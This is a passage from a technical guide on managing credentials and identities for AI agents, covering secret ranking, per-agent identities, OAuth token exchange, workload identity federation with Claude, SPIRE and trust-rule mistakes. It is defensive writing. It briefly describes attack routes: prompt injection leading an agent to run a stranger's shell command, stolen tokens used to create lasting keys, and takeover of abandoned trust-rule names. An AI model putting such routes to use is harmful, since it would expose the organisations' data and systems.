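Reach scores 3 for customer data or broad access to a cloud account, 2 for spending money or reading limited data, and 1 for anything less. For copies and for agents, one or two scores 1, three to five scores 2, and six or more scores 3. The priority is then:

**reach × (copies + agents)**

The score adds copies and agents because each is another way for the secret to leak, then multiplies the total by reach because reach determines how much damage a leak can do. The fourth answer determines what will replace the credential. If two scores are equal, the credential that is easier to replace goes first. The weights are a judgement call, and a team can change them.

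The organisation doesn't need to score two kinds of credential. It should assume that any key that has been public is stolen and revoke it immediately, and it can remove any key that nothing uses without waiting for a replacement.

### An example with twelve agents

Suppose the online shop now has twelve agents. A scan finds copies of a database password, the model provider's key and a courier company's key. AWS's record also lists an access key that the scan missed. That key was last used fourteen months ago, and a search for its ID finds one copy in an old build job. Configuration files suggest that six agents use the database password. After each of those six gets its own client name, the remaining unnamed connections are traced to a seventh agent.

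| Credential | Reach | Copies | Agents | Better method available? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database password | Customer and order data (3) | 8 (3) | 7 (3) | No, the database accepts only passwords | 18 |
| Model provider's key | Model use at the shop's expense (2) | 5 (2) | 12 (3) | Yes, federation | 10 |
| Courier's key | Delivery addresses, parcels at the shop's expense (2) | 2 (1) | 2 (1) | No, and the contract ends on 31 March | 4 |
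| Old AWS key | All stored files (3) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | None needed | 3 |

The shop removes the AWS key first because nothing uses it. It then deals with the database password, the model provider's key and the courier's key, in that order. Anthropic advises starting with the most widely shared credential, which here would be the model provider's key, since all twelve agents use it. The rule the shop follows puts the database password ahead of that key because losing customer data would be worse than paying for a thief's use of the model.

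Then a developer unpacks the shop's public npm package for printing shipping labels and finds the courier's key inside. The build process had added it, so the scan of the source code missed it. Even with the top score for copies, the key would rise only to 8, still below the model provider's key, so keys that have been exposed publicly need an exception. The courier's key now comes first, followed by the AWS key, the database password and the model provider's key. Withdrawing the package isn't enough, because a thief may already have downloaded it. The shop therefore revokes the courier's key, gets a new one for the two agents that need it, and checks its courier bill for parcels it didn't send.

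The shop can now sort its findings into four groups:

- **Delete now:** the old AWS key and the published courier key.
- **Replace by federation:** the model provider's key. The provider can accept the identities that the agents already have from their cloud platform.
- **Put behind a broker:** the database password. A broker is a service that holds the secret and adds it to the agents' requests, so the agents never see it.
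- **Keep for a stated time with an owner:** the new courier key, until the contract ends on 31 March.

The broker group may be large at first. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many MCP tools use API keys because some of the services behind them don't support OAuth.

The last group needs the most discipline, since a temporary exception can easily become permanent. The shop should record a named owner, the reason for keeping the key and the date it must be removed. If the person who created the key is leaving, someone else should own it. Okta notes that deleting an employee's account often deletes the keys created under it, which would stop the agents that use them. If the shop renews the courier contract, the key should move behind the broker.

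## Giving each agent its own identity

If the online shop changes its shared database password and gives the new one to the same seven agents, copies of the old one stop working, but the database still can't tell the agents apart. The shop should instead create seven credentials, one for each agent and limited to that agent's work.

### What a shared account costs

Suppose one of the seven agents deletes 4,000 orders. If the agents shared an account, an engineer couldn't tell from the log which one did it. Giving each agent its own account would let the engineer identify the agent from the log entry and check what it had been reading.

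The engineer could also stop the agent before finding out what went wrong. Microsoft, which runs the identity provider Entra, recommends separate identities partly because an administrator can then disable one agent without affecting the others. With a shared account, whoever is on call may hesitate to disable all seven agents on a guess.

A shared account also must have every permission that any of its users needs. The shop's stock agent only needs to read the stock table, but with the shared password it can change orders too. That is dangerous even if nobody steals the password, because a malicious ticket or a mistake by the model can trigger any action the account allows. Microsoft gives the example of three retail agents that handle store stock, product comparisons and suppliers' stock. One team builds all three and runs them side by side, but each has its own identity and can reach only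 its own resources.

Employees sometimes also lend agents their own logins. NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo say this has quickly become common, based on public comments and industry discussions, but they give no percentage. The analysis of 5,205 MCP servers looked at how software authenticates, so it doesn't show how many organisations share credentials either.

### Ten agents and thirty permissions

If ten agents each need three permissions on a system and none of the permissions overlap, a shared account has to hold all thirty, while separate accounts hold three each.

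| | One shared account | Ten separate accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions each agent can use | 30 | 3 |
| Permissions one stolen credential exposes | 30 | 3 |
| Agents that stop when the shop revokes it | 10 | 1 |
| Total downtime, at 15 minutes to restore each agent | 13 hours 45 minutes | 15 minutes |

The last row assumes one engineer restores the agents one at a time. With the shared account, the first agent is down for 15 minutes and the tenth for 150, for a total of 825 minutes across all ten.

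Separate accounts reduce the number of permissions a stolen credential exposes, but they don't make a theft less likely. Suppose each of the ten agents has a 2% chance of leaking its credential in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, under either design. A leak of the shared credential exposes all thirty permissions, so the expected number exposed in a year is 0.18 × 30, or about 5.5. With separate accounts, each leak exposes three permissions, so the expected number is 10 × 0.02 × 3, or 0.6, about a ninth as many.

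The advantage is often smaller in practice. If every agent needs permission to read tickets plus two unique permissions, the shared account holds 21 permissions instead of 30. An intruder who finds all ten credentials in one file gets every permission under either design. If an administrator gives each new account all 30 permissions, one stolen credential exposes as much as the shared account did, although the log is clearer and the shop can still revoke one account at a time.

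### What counts as one agent

It isn't always obvious how many agents an organisation has. Suppose the shop runs its support agent in three countries, with six copies in each, and every copy answers hundreds of tickets a day. The shop could count one agent, three, eighteen or several thousand.

| One identity for each | Identities in this example | What the identity alone can't separate |
|---|---|---|
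| Product | 1 | The three countries |
| Deployment | 3 | The six copies in a country |
| Running copy | 18 at a time | The tickets that one copy handles |
| Task | Thousands a day | Steps within one ticket |

An agent that works alongside a team could also have a separate identity for each chat channel, because the channel often determines which data the agent should see.

#### One identity per deployment

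Google Cloud gives an agent an identity when someone deploys it, and derives that identity from the cloud resource that hosts the agent. The identity follows SPIFFE, an open standard for naming and authenticating programs, and looks like a web address ending in the resource's ID. Developers can't create long-lived keys for it. The feature works with Agent Runtime, Gemini Enterprise and Cloud Run.

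If a team deletes a Google Cloud agent and deploys a replacement with the same name and code, the replacement gets a new identity and none of the old permissions. This means nobody can gain access just by reusing a retired agent's name. But even a routine replacement can't do its work until an administrator grants the permissions again.

AWS's *Understanding workload identities* describes a similar arrangement in AgentCore, the company's platform for running agents. AgentCore creates an identity for each agent a team deploys through its runtime or gateway, and teams can manually create identities for agents they host elsewhere. An agent uses this identity to obtain stored credentials and tokens. To reach AWS's own services, it uses an IAM role, a set of permissions a program can take on, so two agents with the same role would still share permissions for those services.

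KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS previewed per-agent identities, called "IAM for agents", at its re:Invent conference. The report is dated 2 December, so it is too early to plan a migration around these identities.

#### One identity per role

In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's default is one identity for each "logical agent", meaning each agent with its own responsibilities. Extra copies of the same agent share its identity. In its best-practice guide, Microsoft asks for a unique identity per agent "instance". This probably means each agent that a team creates from a template, not each running copy, which would be consistent with the default.

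Microsoft calls the template a blueprint. *Your AI Agent Doesn't Need an API Key* explains in a worked example that the blueprint holds the credentials and an agent identity has none of its own. This is convenient, but it puts a shared secret back into the design. If the ten agents in the earlier example used one blueprint, each would still have its own name in the log and its own permissions, but a thief with the blueprint's credential could use all thirty permissions. Microsoft therefore recommends one blueprint per trust boundary, meaning a group of agents that a single break-in would probably expose together anyway.

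Entra Agent ID was generally available by May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026). Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building agents, now gives every new agent an Entra identity, and KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* (2026) reports that administrators can't opt out. In November, Microsoft (2026) extended these identities to agents from other platforms, including Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI, in a preview that it expects to finish rolling out in December. It also says organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its management product, since May. This shows that automatic registration works at a large scale, but the figure doesn't measure whether those agents have sensible permissions.

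#### One identity per chat channel

Claude Tag, which is in public beta, lets a team assign tasks to Claude in Slack. In a channel, Claude uses service accounts that an administrator set up, and Anthropic says everyone in the channel gets the same access through Claude. For example, people in an engineering channel can have access to code that people in a legal channel can't get through Claude there.

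Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether each public Slack channel has its own agent identity. The Anthropic token reference says that an agent belongs to one channel, while *Agent identity in Claude Tag* says that each private channel has its own identity and the public channels in a workspace share one. The admin settings don't show agent IDs, so an administrator who needs to know can send a request from each of two public channels and compare the IDs in the receiving service's logs. Deleting and recreating a channel produces a new agent ID, so any rule that lists the old ID needs updating.

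Claude's requests to a service may not show which channel they came from. On GitHub, all of Claude's pull requests appear under the same Claude GitHub App, with a link to the Slack thread. Anthropic's *Connect a Google Cloud identity* describes two options for Google Cloud. If the administrator grants permissions directly to a channel's agent, the storage log shows the agent's full ID. If Claude acts through a Google service account, the log shows that account, which several channels may use. An organisation that wants to trace actions to a channel should choose the direct grant, and it must also turn on the relevant Google logs, which are off by default.

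#### One identity per task

Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, argues that each running copy of an agent should get a new identity for each task, and that identities should never be reused. Artis reasons that the right permissions can't be chosen when the agent is deployed, because nobody can predict which steps a model will take. Artis proposes that a broker issue permissions when the task begins, for five minutes by default, and never beyond a ceiling set for the application.

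The essay supports this with a calculation. If 100 agents finish tasks in two minutes but hold 15-minute tokens, each token stays usable for 13 minutes after the work ends. At 1,000 tasks per agent per day, that adds up to 21,666 hours in which a thief could use a leftover token. If each agent does one task at a time, however, only 720 tasks fit into a day, and the total falls to 15,600 hours. That is still a large number, but it is a reason for shorter tokens and not for new identities, because an agent with a permanent identity can receive a different token for every ticket.

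Choosing the ceiling still involves predicting what the agent will need, but temporary permissions reduce what a compromised agent can do between tasks. Just-in-time access grants a privilege only while somebody needs it, and in November Microsoft (2026) extended it to AI agents as a preview feature.

#### The IETF draft

A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, would give every agent exactly one identifier. Pieter Kasselman and three co-authors from AWS, Zscaler and Ping Identity filed the draft in March, and API Evangelist's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* summarises it. The draft treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program, and uses the naming scheme of the IETF's WIMSE group, which works on identifying programs across systems. A SPIFFE ID also qualifies. The identifier stays the same for the life of the workload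 identity because permissions and logs depend on it.

Requiring one identifier per agent doesn't settle whether two copies of an agent count as one agent or two. The draft is also some way from being a standard. When API Evangelist described it, it was an individual submission that no working group had adopted, and it was due to expire on 3 September 2026. But it draws on established standards, so an organisation can use the same methods without waiting for it.

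#### Choosing a unit

Microsoft's approach seems the best default for most organisations. A team should create separate identities if it wants to know which agent acted, give the agents different permissions, or retire them at different times. In the support example, the three countries probably need an identity each, because each should see only its own customers. The six copies in each country do the same work with the same data, so they can share one. Test and production versions should have separate identities too, or a break-in at the less protected test system could expose real orders.

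### Acting for a person

An agent often acts for someone. If Lena in customer service asks the support agent to refund an order, the payment service should be able to record that Lena requested the refund and that the agent carried it out.

OAuth 2.0 has a standard method for this called token exchange, which RFC 8693 defines:

1. Lena signs in, and the shop's application receives a token for her.
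2. The agent sends Lena's token and its own token to the identity provider, and says which service it wants to call.
3. The provider checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Lena.
4. The provider returns a new token for that service, which can carry fewer permissions than Lena has.

The main contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "lena@shop.example",
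  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "payments",
  "scope": "refund:create",
  "exp": 1796470200
}
```

The `sub` field, short for subject, identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` identifies the agent as the current actor. The other fields give the service that should accept the token, the permission and the expiry time. If the support agent hands the refund to a second agent, the next token can put the second agent in `act` and nest the support agent inside it. Under the standard, the current actor is the only one of these actors a service may consider when deciding whether to allow a request, and the earlier ones are informational.

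AWS and Google both support recording the agent's identity alongside the user's. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) announces the feature's general availability in 14 regions. The agent can exchange the user's token for a narrower one that contains both identities, without asking the user for consent again. AWS also describes an agent that reads a database with temporary credentials tagged for the user, so the database can apply that user's limits. Google Cloud's logs show both identities when an agent acts for a user.

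An agent running a scheduled job may have no user to record. In Entra, the agent is then the subject of its own token. When it acts for a signed-in user, the user is the subject and the agent is the actor. An agent that does both kinds of work needs both kinds of token. For scheduled work, the organisation should record an employee who is responsible for the agent, because the token won't identify one.

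#### When the log shows only the person

An agent that uses only Lena's token looks like Lena. According to Microsoft's internal proposal *Augmenting Delegated Tokens for AI Agent Identity in Teams* (April 2026), the audit log then attributes the agent's work to the employee, and administrators can't set stricter rules for the agent than for the person. If the agent misbehaves, they have to restrict the employee's account. Some teams had tried putting the agent's name in brackets at the start of each chat message, but anyone can type that.

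The same problem arises when an agent runs on a laptop under an employee's account. NIST warns that the agent then has broad access and may act without the employee's full understanding or consent. A company has even less control over agents that its customers bring. If a customer gives an agent their password, the company may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. NIST says work on credentials that would link such an agent to its user is still at an early stage.

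#### When the log shows only the agent

Teleport, which sells access-control software, describes a user who asks an agent to list the company's storage folders on AWS. The request appears in the log under an account called something like `agentcore-bot`, with no sign of who asked. Teleport adds that when an employee leaves, the access they had through the agent can remain.

An agent can also let people use resources they don't have permission to access themselves. In Claude Tag, a channel member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel has access. Claude's identity token contains nothing about the person who asked, so the receiving service can't check that person's permissions.

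Anthropic has Claude use the channel's own accounts in a channel because several people may be directing it at once, and there is no obvious answer to whose permissions should apply. Claude may also continue a task after the person who asked has logged off. Using the channel's accounts also prevents colleagues from reaching one member's private documents through the shared agent. For personal work in direct messages, Claude uses the person's own accounts, and it can also use them for a task in a channel if that person agrees.

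The channel approach makes sense if everyone in the channel is entitled to the same data. Anthropic says administrators can limit a channel's access to what its least-privileged member may see. This is the safer setting, but someone has to review it whenever a new member joins. Anthropic plans to add a check that would allow an action only if both the channel and the requesting user have permission. Until that is available, a company with strict internal divisions should keep sensitive tools out of channels whose members have different permissions.

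#### Checking what the logs record

Even if a token contains both identities, a service may not log them clearly. Microsoft says Entra's audit logs don't distinguish agents from other accounts by default. An agent's own actions appear under a service principal, which is the older type of Entra identity for software. Actions by an agent's user account appear as a user's. An investigator has to look up the account's ID to find out whether it belongs to an agent. The IETF draft would require tamper-evident records of the agent, the person it acted for, the resource and the decision.

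The shop can test this before an incident. Lena asks the agent to make a harmless change, and a colleague who wasn't told about it tries to work out from the logs who requested the change and which agent made it.

### The cost of many identities

The most practical objection to separate identities is that someone has to manage them. In its April proposal, Microsoft warned about agents with full user accounts, the kind that can have a mailbox and appear in Teams. Each account took 10 to 15 minutes to set up, and a company's directory could hold 300,000 objects by default. Deleted accounts counted toward that limit for about 30 days, so if 100,000 employees each started one such agent a day, the directory would need room for about 3 million objects, ten times the default.

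That is a good argument against giving every short session a full user account. Microsoft now recommends such accounts only for agents that need a mailbox or something similar. For short sessions, the April proposal would add a session number, marked as belonging to an agent, to the employee's token. Each session would then have its own record without needing a new directory entry, and an administrator could end it without logging the employee out.

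Longer-lived agents are easier to handle because the platform can create their identities automatically. However, Entra allows only 250 identities per blueprint when a non-Microsoft management platform creates them with its own permissions, so a company with 1,000 such agents would need at least four blueprints. People also still have to decide what each agent should be allowed to do. Access packages reduce that work by offering standard sets of permissions that an administrator can approve for similar agents.

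Creating an agent's identity automatically also doesn't guarantee control over the agent. KBY Technologies reports that Entra's Conditional Access policies, which can block a risky agent, require particular licences and don't apply to access by API key. An agent with a new identity can therefore bypass these policies if its old key still works.

#### Orphaned accounts

With more identities, an organisation also has more to remember to clean up. Deleting an agent on Google Cloud leaves its permission entries behind, inactive, until someone removes them. In Entra, deleting an agent's identity leaves any associated user account in the directory. That account can't log in, but an administrator has to delete it by hand. By contrast, deleting an agent in Copilot Studio also deletes its identity, and KBY Technologies advises exporting the audit trail first.

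Microsoft gives every agent a sponsor, a person or group responsible for its purpose. It recommends that sponsors confirm every six to twelve months that the agent is still needed, and that administrators check every quarter for agents with no sponsor or no recent activity. Microsoft can also transfer sponsorship automatically when a sponsor leaves or changes jobs.

Sharing an account still leaves orphaned credentials behind and makes them harder to find. When the shop retires one of the seven agents, the database password on that agent's old server still works because the other six need it. Those six keep the account active, so a search for inactive accounts won't find it. If the retired agent had its own account, the shop could see that it was unused and delete it.

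#### Identical copies

The case for sharing an identity is strongest for the six copies of the support agent in one country. They run the same code for the same purpose, and an automatic system may start and stop them as demand changes. Giving each copy its own permissions would add work without making any of them safer. Microsoft says that running more copies is not a reason to create more identities.

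The six copies can share an identity without sharing a secret. Each can have its own private key and a certificate with the common name `support-agent`, and its software can write a separate copy number to the log. The database gives all six the same permissions, and an engineer can still find out which copy handled a ticket. If an intruder breaks into one copy's machine, the shop can shut that machine down and stop renewing its certificate while the other five continue to answer customers.

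## Issuing credentials without storing a secret

The support agent has to get a certificate that names it before it can present one to a database. If it logs in to the identity provider with a password, the shop still has a password to protect. A secrets manager doesn't solve this, because the agent needs a credential to open it. Engineers call this the "secret zero" problem: an organisation that locks away its secrets still needs another secret to unlock them.

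The platform that runs an agent can identify it without needing a password from it. A cloud company has a record of which machines it started and for which customer, and an operating system can identify the program behind a request. The platform can put this information in a signed document, which the agent then exchanges for its other credentials.

The private key the platform uses to sign these documents is still a secret, and anyone who stole it could impersonate every agent. But the key stays with the platform's operators, so an agent that leaks its whole configuration doesn't leak the key.

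### SPIFFE and SPIRE

SPIFFE, the naming standard behind Google Cloud's agent identities, also defines the documents that prove a name. Each is either an X.509 certificate, which suits mutual TLS, or a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for signed tokens. SPIRE is open-source software that issues both. It has a central server that signs the documents and a helper program on every machine where agents run. The helper is called the "SPIRE Agent", but it is not an AI agent.

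An administrator first registers each agent with the server. The entry for the shop's stock agent might link the name `spiffe://shop.example/stock-agent` to any program that runs in the `stock` section of a Kubernetes cluster under the account `stock-agent`. On a machine without Kubernetes, the entry could identify the program by its Unix user ID instead.

SPIRE then checks the machine. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* uses AWS as its example:

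1. The helper starts and asks AWS for an instance identity document, which describes the machine.
2. The helper sends the document to the SPIRE server.
3. The server asks AWS whether the document is valid. It may also look up other facts, such as the machine's tags.
4. The server gives the helper an identity of its own and a list of the agents that may run on that machine.
5. The helper gets certificates for those agents and keeps them ready.

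The check on the process happens when the stock agent asks for its certificate:

1. The agent connects to the helper through a local socket, a channel that exists only on that machine. It sends no password.
2. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, then looks up that process's user, container or Kubernetes account.
3. If these match the registered entry, the helper gives the agent its certificate.

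*AI Identity* (2026) points out that a rogue process on the same machine can't get another program's credential just by asking for it, because the check would find the wrong user or container. But if all the shop's agents run under one Unix user and the entries list only that user, any of them could collect the others' certificates. The check also can't detect prompt injection. A shell command that the stock agent runs on a stranger's instructions normally has the same user and container as the agent, so it passes.

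When a machine has no cloud platform to confirm its identity, SPIRE can check a key in a security chip, or an administrator can give the helper a single-use secret called a join token. Someone who steals the token could register their own machine with it, but only if it hasn't been used yet.

The documents expire quickly, and the helper gets new ones automatically. According to Anthropic's *Use WIF with SPIFFE*, a JWT from SPIRE lasts five minutes by default.

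*AIP* (2026) lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies that use SPIFFE in production, but describes SPIRE's need for dedicated servers as an obstacle for agents. A small company whose agents all run on one cloud probably doesn't need SPIRE, since the cloud already issues identities. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) also explains that SPIRE can identify only programs on infrastructure that its operator knows and controls, while many agents work across several organisations.

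### Exchanging a token at another company

An outside company has no reason to accept documents from the shop's SPIRE server or Kubernetes cluster until the two sides set up federation, in which one service accepts identities from another organisation's identity provider. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) traces the name "workload identity federation" to Google Cloud in 2021. Cloud companies have since adopted the practice, but no single standard defines it.

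Suppose the stock agent runs in Kubernetes and needs to call Claude. Kubernetes can give it a token with these contents:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://k8s.shop.example",
  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:stock:stock-agent",
  "aud": ["https://api.anthropic.com"],
  "exp": 1796470200,
  "jti": "0d9c6a52"
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the issuer, here the shop's cluster, and `jti` is the token's serial number. The cluster publishes its public keys, so Anthropic can check the signature without sharing any secret with the shop. The `aud` field names the token's intended recipient, which prevents that recipient from reusing the token elsewhere. If the agent sent the courier company a token with the courier as its audience, Anthropic would reject that token if the courier presented it.

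Anthropic then returns its own token, with separate permissions and a separate expiry time. OpenAI offers a similar exchange, and its *Workload identity token exchange* covers X.509 certificates as well as tokens. Anthropic's exchange accepts only JWTs, so an agent with only a SPIRE certificate must also request a JWT from SPIRE.

### Claude's federation step by step

Anthropic calls its feature Workload Identity Federation, or WIF. An administrator sets up three things, which Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes in detail:

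| Object | What it defines | For the stock agent |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Whose signatures Anthropic accepts, and where to find the public keys | The shop's Kubernetes cluster |
| Service account | The account the agent acts as within Claude | `stock-agent` |
| Rule | Which of the issuer's tokens may use that account, with what permissions and for how long | Tokens with the `sub` and `aud` values shown above |

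The shop's twelve agents can share the issuer, but each should have its own service account and rule, which makes 25 objects in all. Each agent also needs its own account in Kubernetes, because programs that don't specify one share a default account and Anthropic couldn't tell them apart.

Many clusters have an internal address that Anthropic can't reach. In that case the administrator uploads the cluster's public keys, as Anthropic's *Use WIF with Kubernetes* explains, and has to upload new ones whenever the cluster changes its signing key.

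When the agent runs, the exchange goes like this:

1. Kubernetes writes a signed token to a file in the agent's container, and replaces it before it expires.
2. Anthropic's software library reads the file and sends the token to Anthropic, along with the IDs of the rule, the organisation and the service account.
3. Anthropic checks the signature, the issuer, the expiry time and the rule's conditions.
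4. Anthropic returns an access token for the service account.
5. The library adds the access token to every request and repeats the exchange before it expires.

The IDs in step 2 aren't secret, so the shop can save them with its code. The container doesn't need a Claude API key and shouldn't have one, because the library would use a leftover key instead of federation.

A token must meet every condition in the rule, and Anthropic doesn't try another rule if that one fails. Anthropic also refuses to save a rule whose only condition is the audience, since it would admit every token the issuer creates for Anthropic. Anthropic's *WIF reference* says that a failed exchange always returns the same message, "Authentication failed", so that an outsider can't work out the rule by trial and error. The authentication history in Claude's admin console shows the real reason, so engineers should look there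 first.

By default, the access token grants the same access as an ordinary API key for the same workspace, including managing stored files. An agent that only sends text to a model can have the narrower `workspace:inference` permission. Anthropic doesn't offer finer-grained permissions, such as read-only access.

In *Anthropic Workload Identity Federation*, Davé calls this a solid design but objects that it secures only one destination and leaves each team to build its own connections. Davé works for Aembit, which sells a central system for managing those connections, and the post still lists OpenAI as accepting only API keys. Even so, the objection is fair for the shop, because Claude's federation does not secure the database password, which scored highest in the shop's ranking.

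### How long a Claude token lasts

Two numbers determine the access token's life. One is the limit in the rule, R. The other is how much life the upstream token (here, the one from Kubernetes) has left at the moment of the exchange, U. In seconds:

**life = the larger of 60 and min(R, 2U)**

If the limit is 3,600 seconds and the Kubernetes token has 600 seconds left, the access token lasts 1,200 seconds (20 minutes), because twice the Kubernetes token's remaining life is less than the limit.

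| Rule's limit (R) | Upstream token's remaining life (U) | 2U | Access token's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 600 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 600 | 3,600 | 7,200 | 600 |
| 600 | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| 3,600 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 86,400 | 3,600 | 7,200 | 7,200 |

The last row uses a rule's maximum limit, 24 hours. By default Anthropic rejects upstream tokens with a total lifetime of more than an hour, so the access token can't last more than two hours whatever the rule allows. Anthropic says the formula stops an access token from outliving the upstream identity by more than a small margin. That margin is at most ten minutes with a ten-minute upstream token, but it can be an hour with a one-hour token, which gives a thief plenty of time to use a stolen access token. The shop should therefore set the limit itself. The setup wizard suggests 600 seconds, while a rule created through the API defaults to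 3,600.

#### Tokens that work only once

Anthropic also accepts each upstream token only once if it has a `jti`, as tokens from recent versions of Kubernetes do. This stops a thief from exchanging a copy of a token the agent has already used, but it can lock out the agent.

The sample settings in Anthropic's Kubernetes guide seem to have this problem. They combine a one-hour Kubernetes token with a ten-minute access token. Kubernetes normally replaces a token after four-fifths of its life, or 48 minutes here. The library tries to refresh the access token after eight minutes, finds the same Kubernetes token in the file, and presents it again. Anthropic refuses it, and the agent's requests probably start to fail about ninety seconds later.

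Swapping the two numbers avoids this. Kubernetes then issues ten-minute tokens, the shortest it allows, and replaces each one after eight minutes. With the rule's limit set to 3,600 seconds, a new Kubernetes token gives a 20-minute access token, and the library won't request another for 18 minutes. Even a Kubernetes token with only two minutes left gives a four-minute access token. The library tries to refresh that one after two minutes, by which time Kubernetes should have written a new token to the file.

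The administrator can also turn off the single-use check, but doing so removes the protection from every rule that uses the same issuer. Anthropic recommends this only as a last resort. A program can get the same refusal after a restart if the file still contains a token it already exchanged.

### Surviving an outage

An agent with a static key can call Claude whenever Claude is running, but federation also requires the token service to be running when the agent needs a new token. The library first tries to refresh the access token 120 seconds before it expires. If that fails, it keeps using the old token, but a failed refresh 30 seconds before expiry produces an error.

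An outage can therefore last 90 seconds without affecting the agent if it begins just as the library makes its first attempt, and much longer if it begins right after a successful refresh. For a token that lasts L seconds, an outage that begins t seconds after the token was issued can last L − 30 − t seconds.

| Token's life | Shortest outage that could cause errors | Average | Longest outage the agent could survive |
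|---|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds | 90 seconds | 330 seconds | 570 seconds |
| 1,200 seconds | 90 seconds | 630 seconds | 1,170 seconds |
| 3,600 seconds | 90 seconds | 1,830 seconds | 3,570 seconds |

The average assumes that an outage is equally likely to begin at any point between two refreshes. A longer token lifetime makes an agent more likely to get through an outage but doesn't improve the worst case, so an agent that must not stop needs a way to pause and retry. Very short lifetimes make things worse, because a 60-second token is already due for a refresh when it arrives. The agent also depends on the shop's own cluster for a current Kubernetes token, since Anthropic won't exchange an expired one.

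### What a stolen token is worth

A thief who copies a token at a random moment in its life can use it for half of that life on average, or ten minutes for a 20-minute token. For Claude the average is 11 minutes, because the library replaces each token two minutes before it expires. The token in use is therefore between zero and 18 minutes old, with an average age of nine minutes.

This arithmetic applies to a thief who gets one copy of a token, for example from a log. An intruder who is still on the machine can keep copying new ones. The library fetches a new 20-minute token every 18 minutes, so an intruder who stays all day can use 80 of them. Shorter token lifetimes limit how long the intruder can keep using Claude after the shop shuts them out, in this example to 20 minutes at most, but they don't shorten the break-in itself.

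The intruder could also steal the Kubernetes token and exchange it before the agent does. That gains no extra time, because a new ten-minute token still gives only 20 minutes of access. The exchange may also reveal the theft, because when the agent presents the same token, Anthropic refuses it and records the reason as `jti_reused`. Faulty retry loops usually cause that entry, but an unexplained one is worth investigating.

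A thief may be able to use a short-lived credential to create a permanent one. If the stolen credential has permission to create keys, ten minutes is enough time to do it. Anthropic tells administrators who connect Claude Tag to Google Cloud not to give Claude's Google identity permission to create keys or tokens, except the one permission Claude needs if it acts through a service account. By default, Claude Tag also blocks requests that would create new credentials, even if the customer's permissions allow them.

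### Trust rules that admit strangers

A valid signature shows who issued a token, but many issuers sign tokens for thousands of customers. The receiving service must therefore also check which customer the token belongs to, and this check is easy to forget.

When Claude Tag connects to Google Cloud, for example, Anthropic issues the token and the customer's Google Cloud project receives it. The administrator creates an identity pool, which determines the outside identities that the project accepts, and can restrict the pool with an attribute condition. Google doesn't require a condition, but Anthropic warns that without one, agents from every other organisation that uses Claude Tag can authenticate to the pool.

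| Condition on the token's subject | Agents that can authenticate |
|---|---|
| None | Those of every Claude Tag organisation |
| Starts with the shop's own prefix, which contains its organisation ID | All of the shop's agents, including ones in channels created later |
| Equals one agent's full ID | That agent only |

A stranger's agent that authenticates into the pool can read the stored files only if the administrator has granted storage access to everyone in the pool rather than to named agents. Anthropic advises against pool-wide grants. Exposing the files therefore takes two mistakes, letting the stranger in and granting access to the whole pool, but both look harmless on a settings page.

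Anthropic's *Identity token reference* lists five checks for anyone who writes their own token verifier: signature, issuer, audience, expiry and subject. Another customer's token can pass the first four. The audience check doesn't prevent this because the audience identifies the token's destination, not its sender, and on AWS it is the same for every Claude Tag organisation. Standard libraries don't check the subject against a list, so someone has to write that check. Claude's settings page makes the administrator tick a box to confirm that the check is in place, but nothing verifies it. The shop should test its rule with one agent it should admit and one it should refuse.

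Rules for calling Claude can contain the same mistake. Google identifies each service account by a long number, and all its customers' numbers come from the same series. Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud* warns that a rule accepting any number that starts with certain digits would match unrelated accounts in other companies' projects, and any of them could get a Claude token at the shop's expense.

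#### Research on build systems

Most published research on these errors concerns GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs such as tests and releases. GitHub signs an identity token for each job, and every customer's tokens come from the same issuer. Datadog Security Labs investigated AWS roles whose trust rules didn't restrict the subject. Such a role accepts a token from any GitHub Actions job, including one an attacker runs in their own repository.

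A rule that checks the subject can still be too loose. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenID Connect* gives the example of a rule that accepts any organisation whose name starts with `PaloAltoNetworks`. An attacker could register `PaloAltoNetworksFake` and satisfy it. Anthropic's Claude Tag prefix avoids this by putting a slash after the organisation ID, so a longer ID can't match.

A correct rule can also become dangerous later. If a company deletes its GitHub organisation but leaves the AWS rule in place, someone else may be able to register the old name and receive tokens that match. Astrix Security calls this attack "Sub:jugation", after the `sub` field. NHI Mgmt Group reports that 14% of the names Astrix found for AWS, and 24% of those for Azure, no longer belonged to anyone. The attack also affects GitLab and Terraform Cloud. An organisation should delete a trust rule before it gives up the name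 in it. Where the issuer offers a permanent ID, the rule should include that too. For Google, Anthropic advises matching both the account number and the email address, because Google never reuses account numbers.

The issuer can also be at fault. According to GBHackers, researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found a flaw in the build service CircleCI that let jobs from a fork, a separate copy of a project, get tokens that opened protected resources. Until CircleCI fixed the flaw, even a customer with a careful trust rule could have been exposed.

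These studies suggest that errors accumulate as rules multiply, though they don't show how often rules for AI agents are wrong. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) also found that a separate rule for each job or repository becomes hard to audit. An organisation with hundreds of agents would do better to generate the rules from one reviewed template than to write each by hand.

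### Protecting the metadata endpoint

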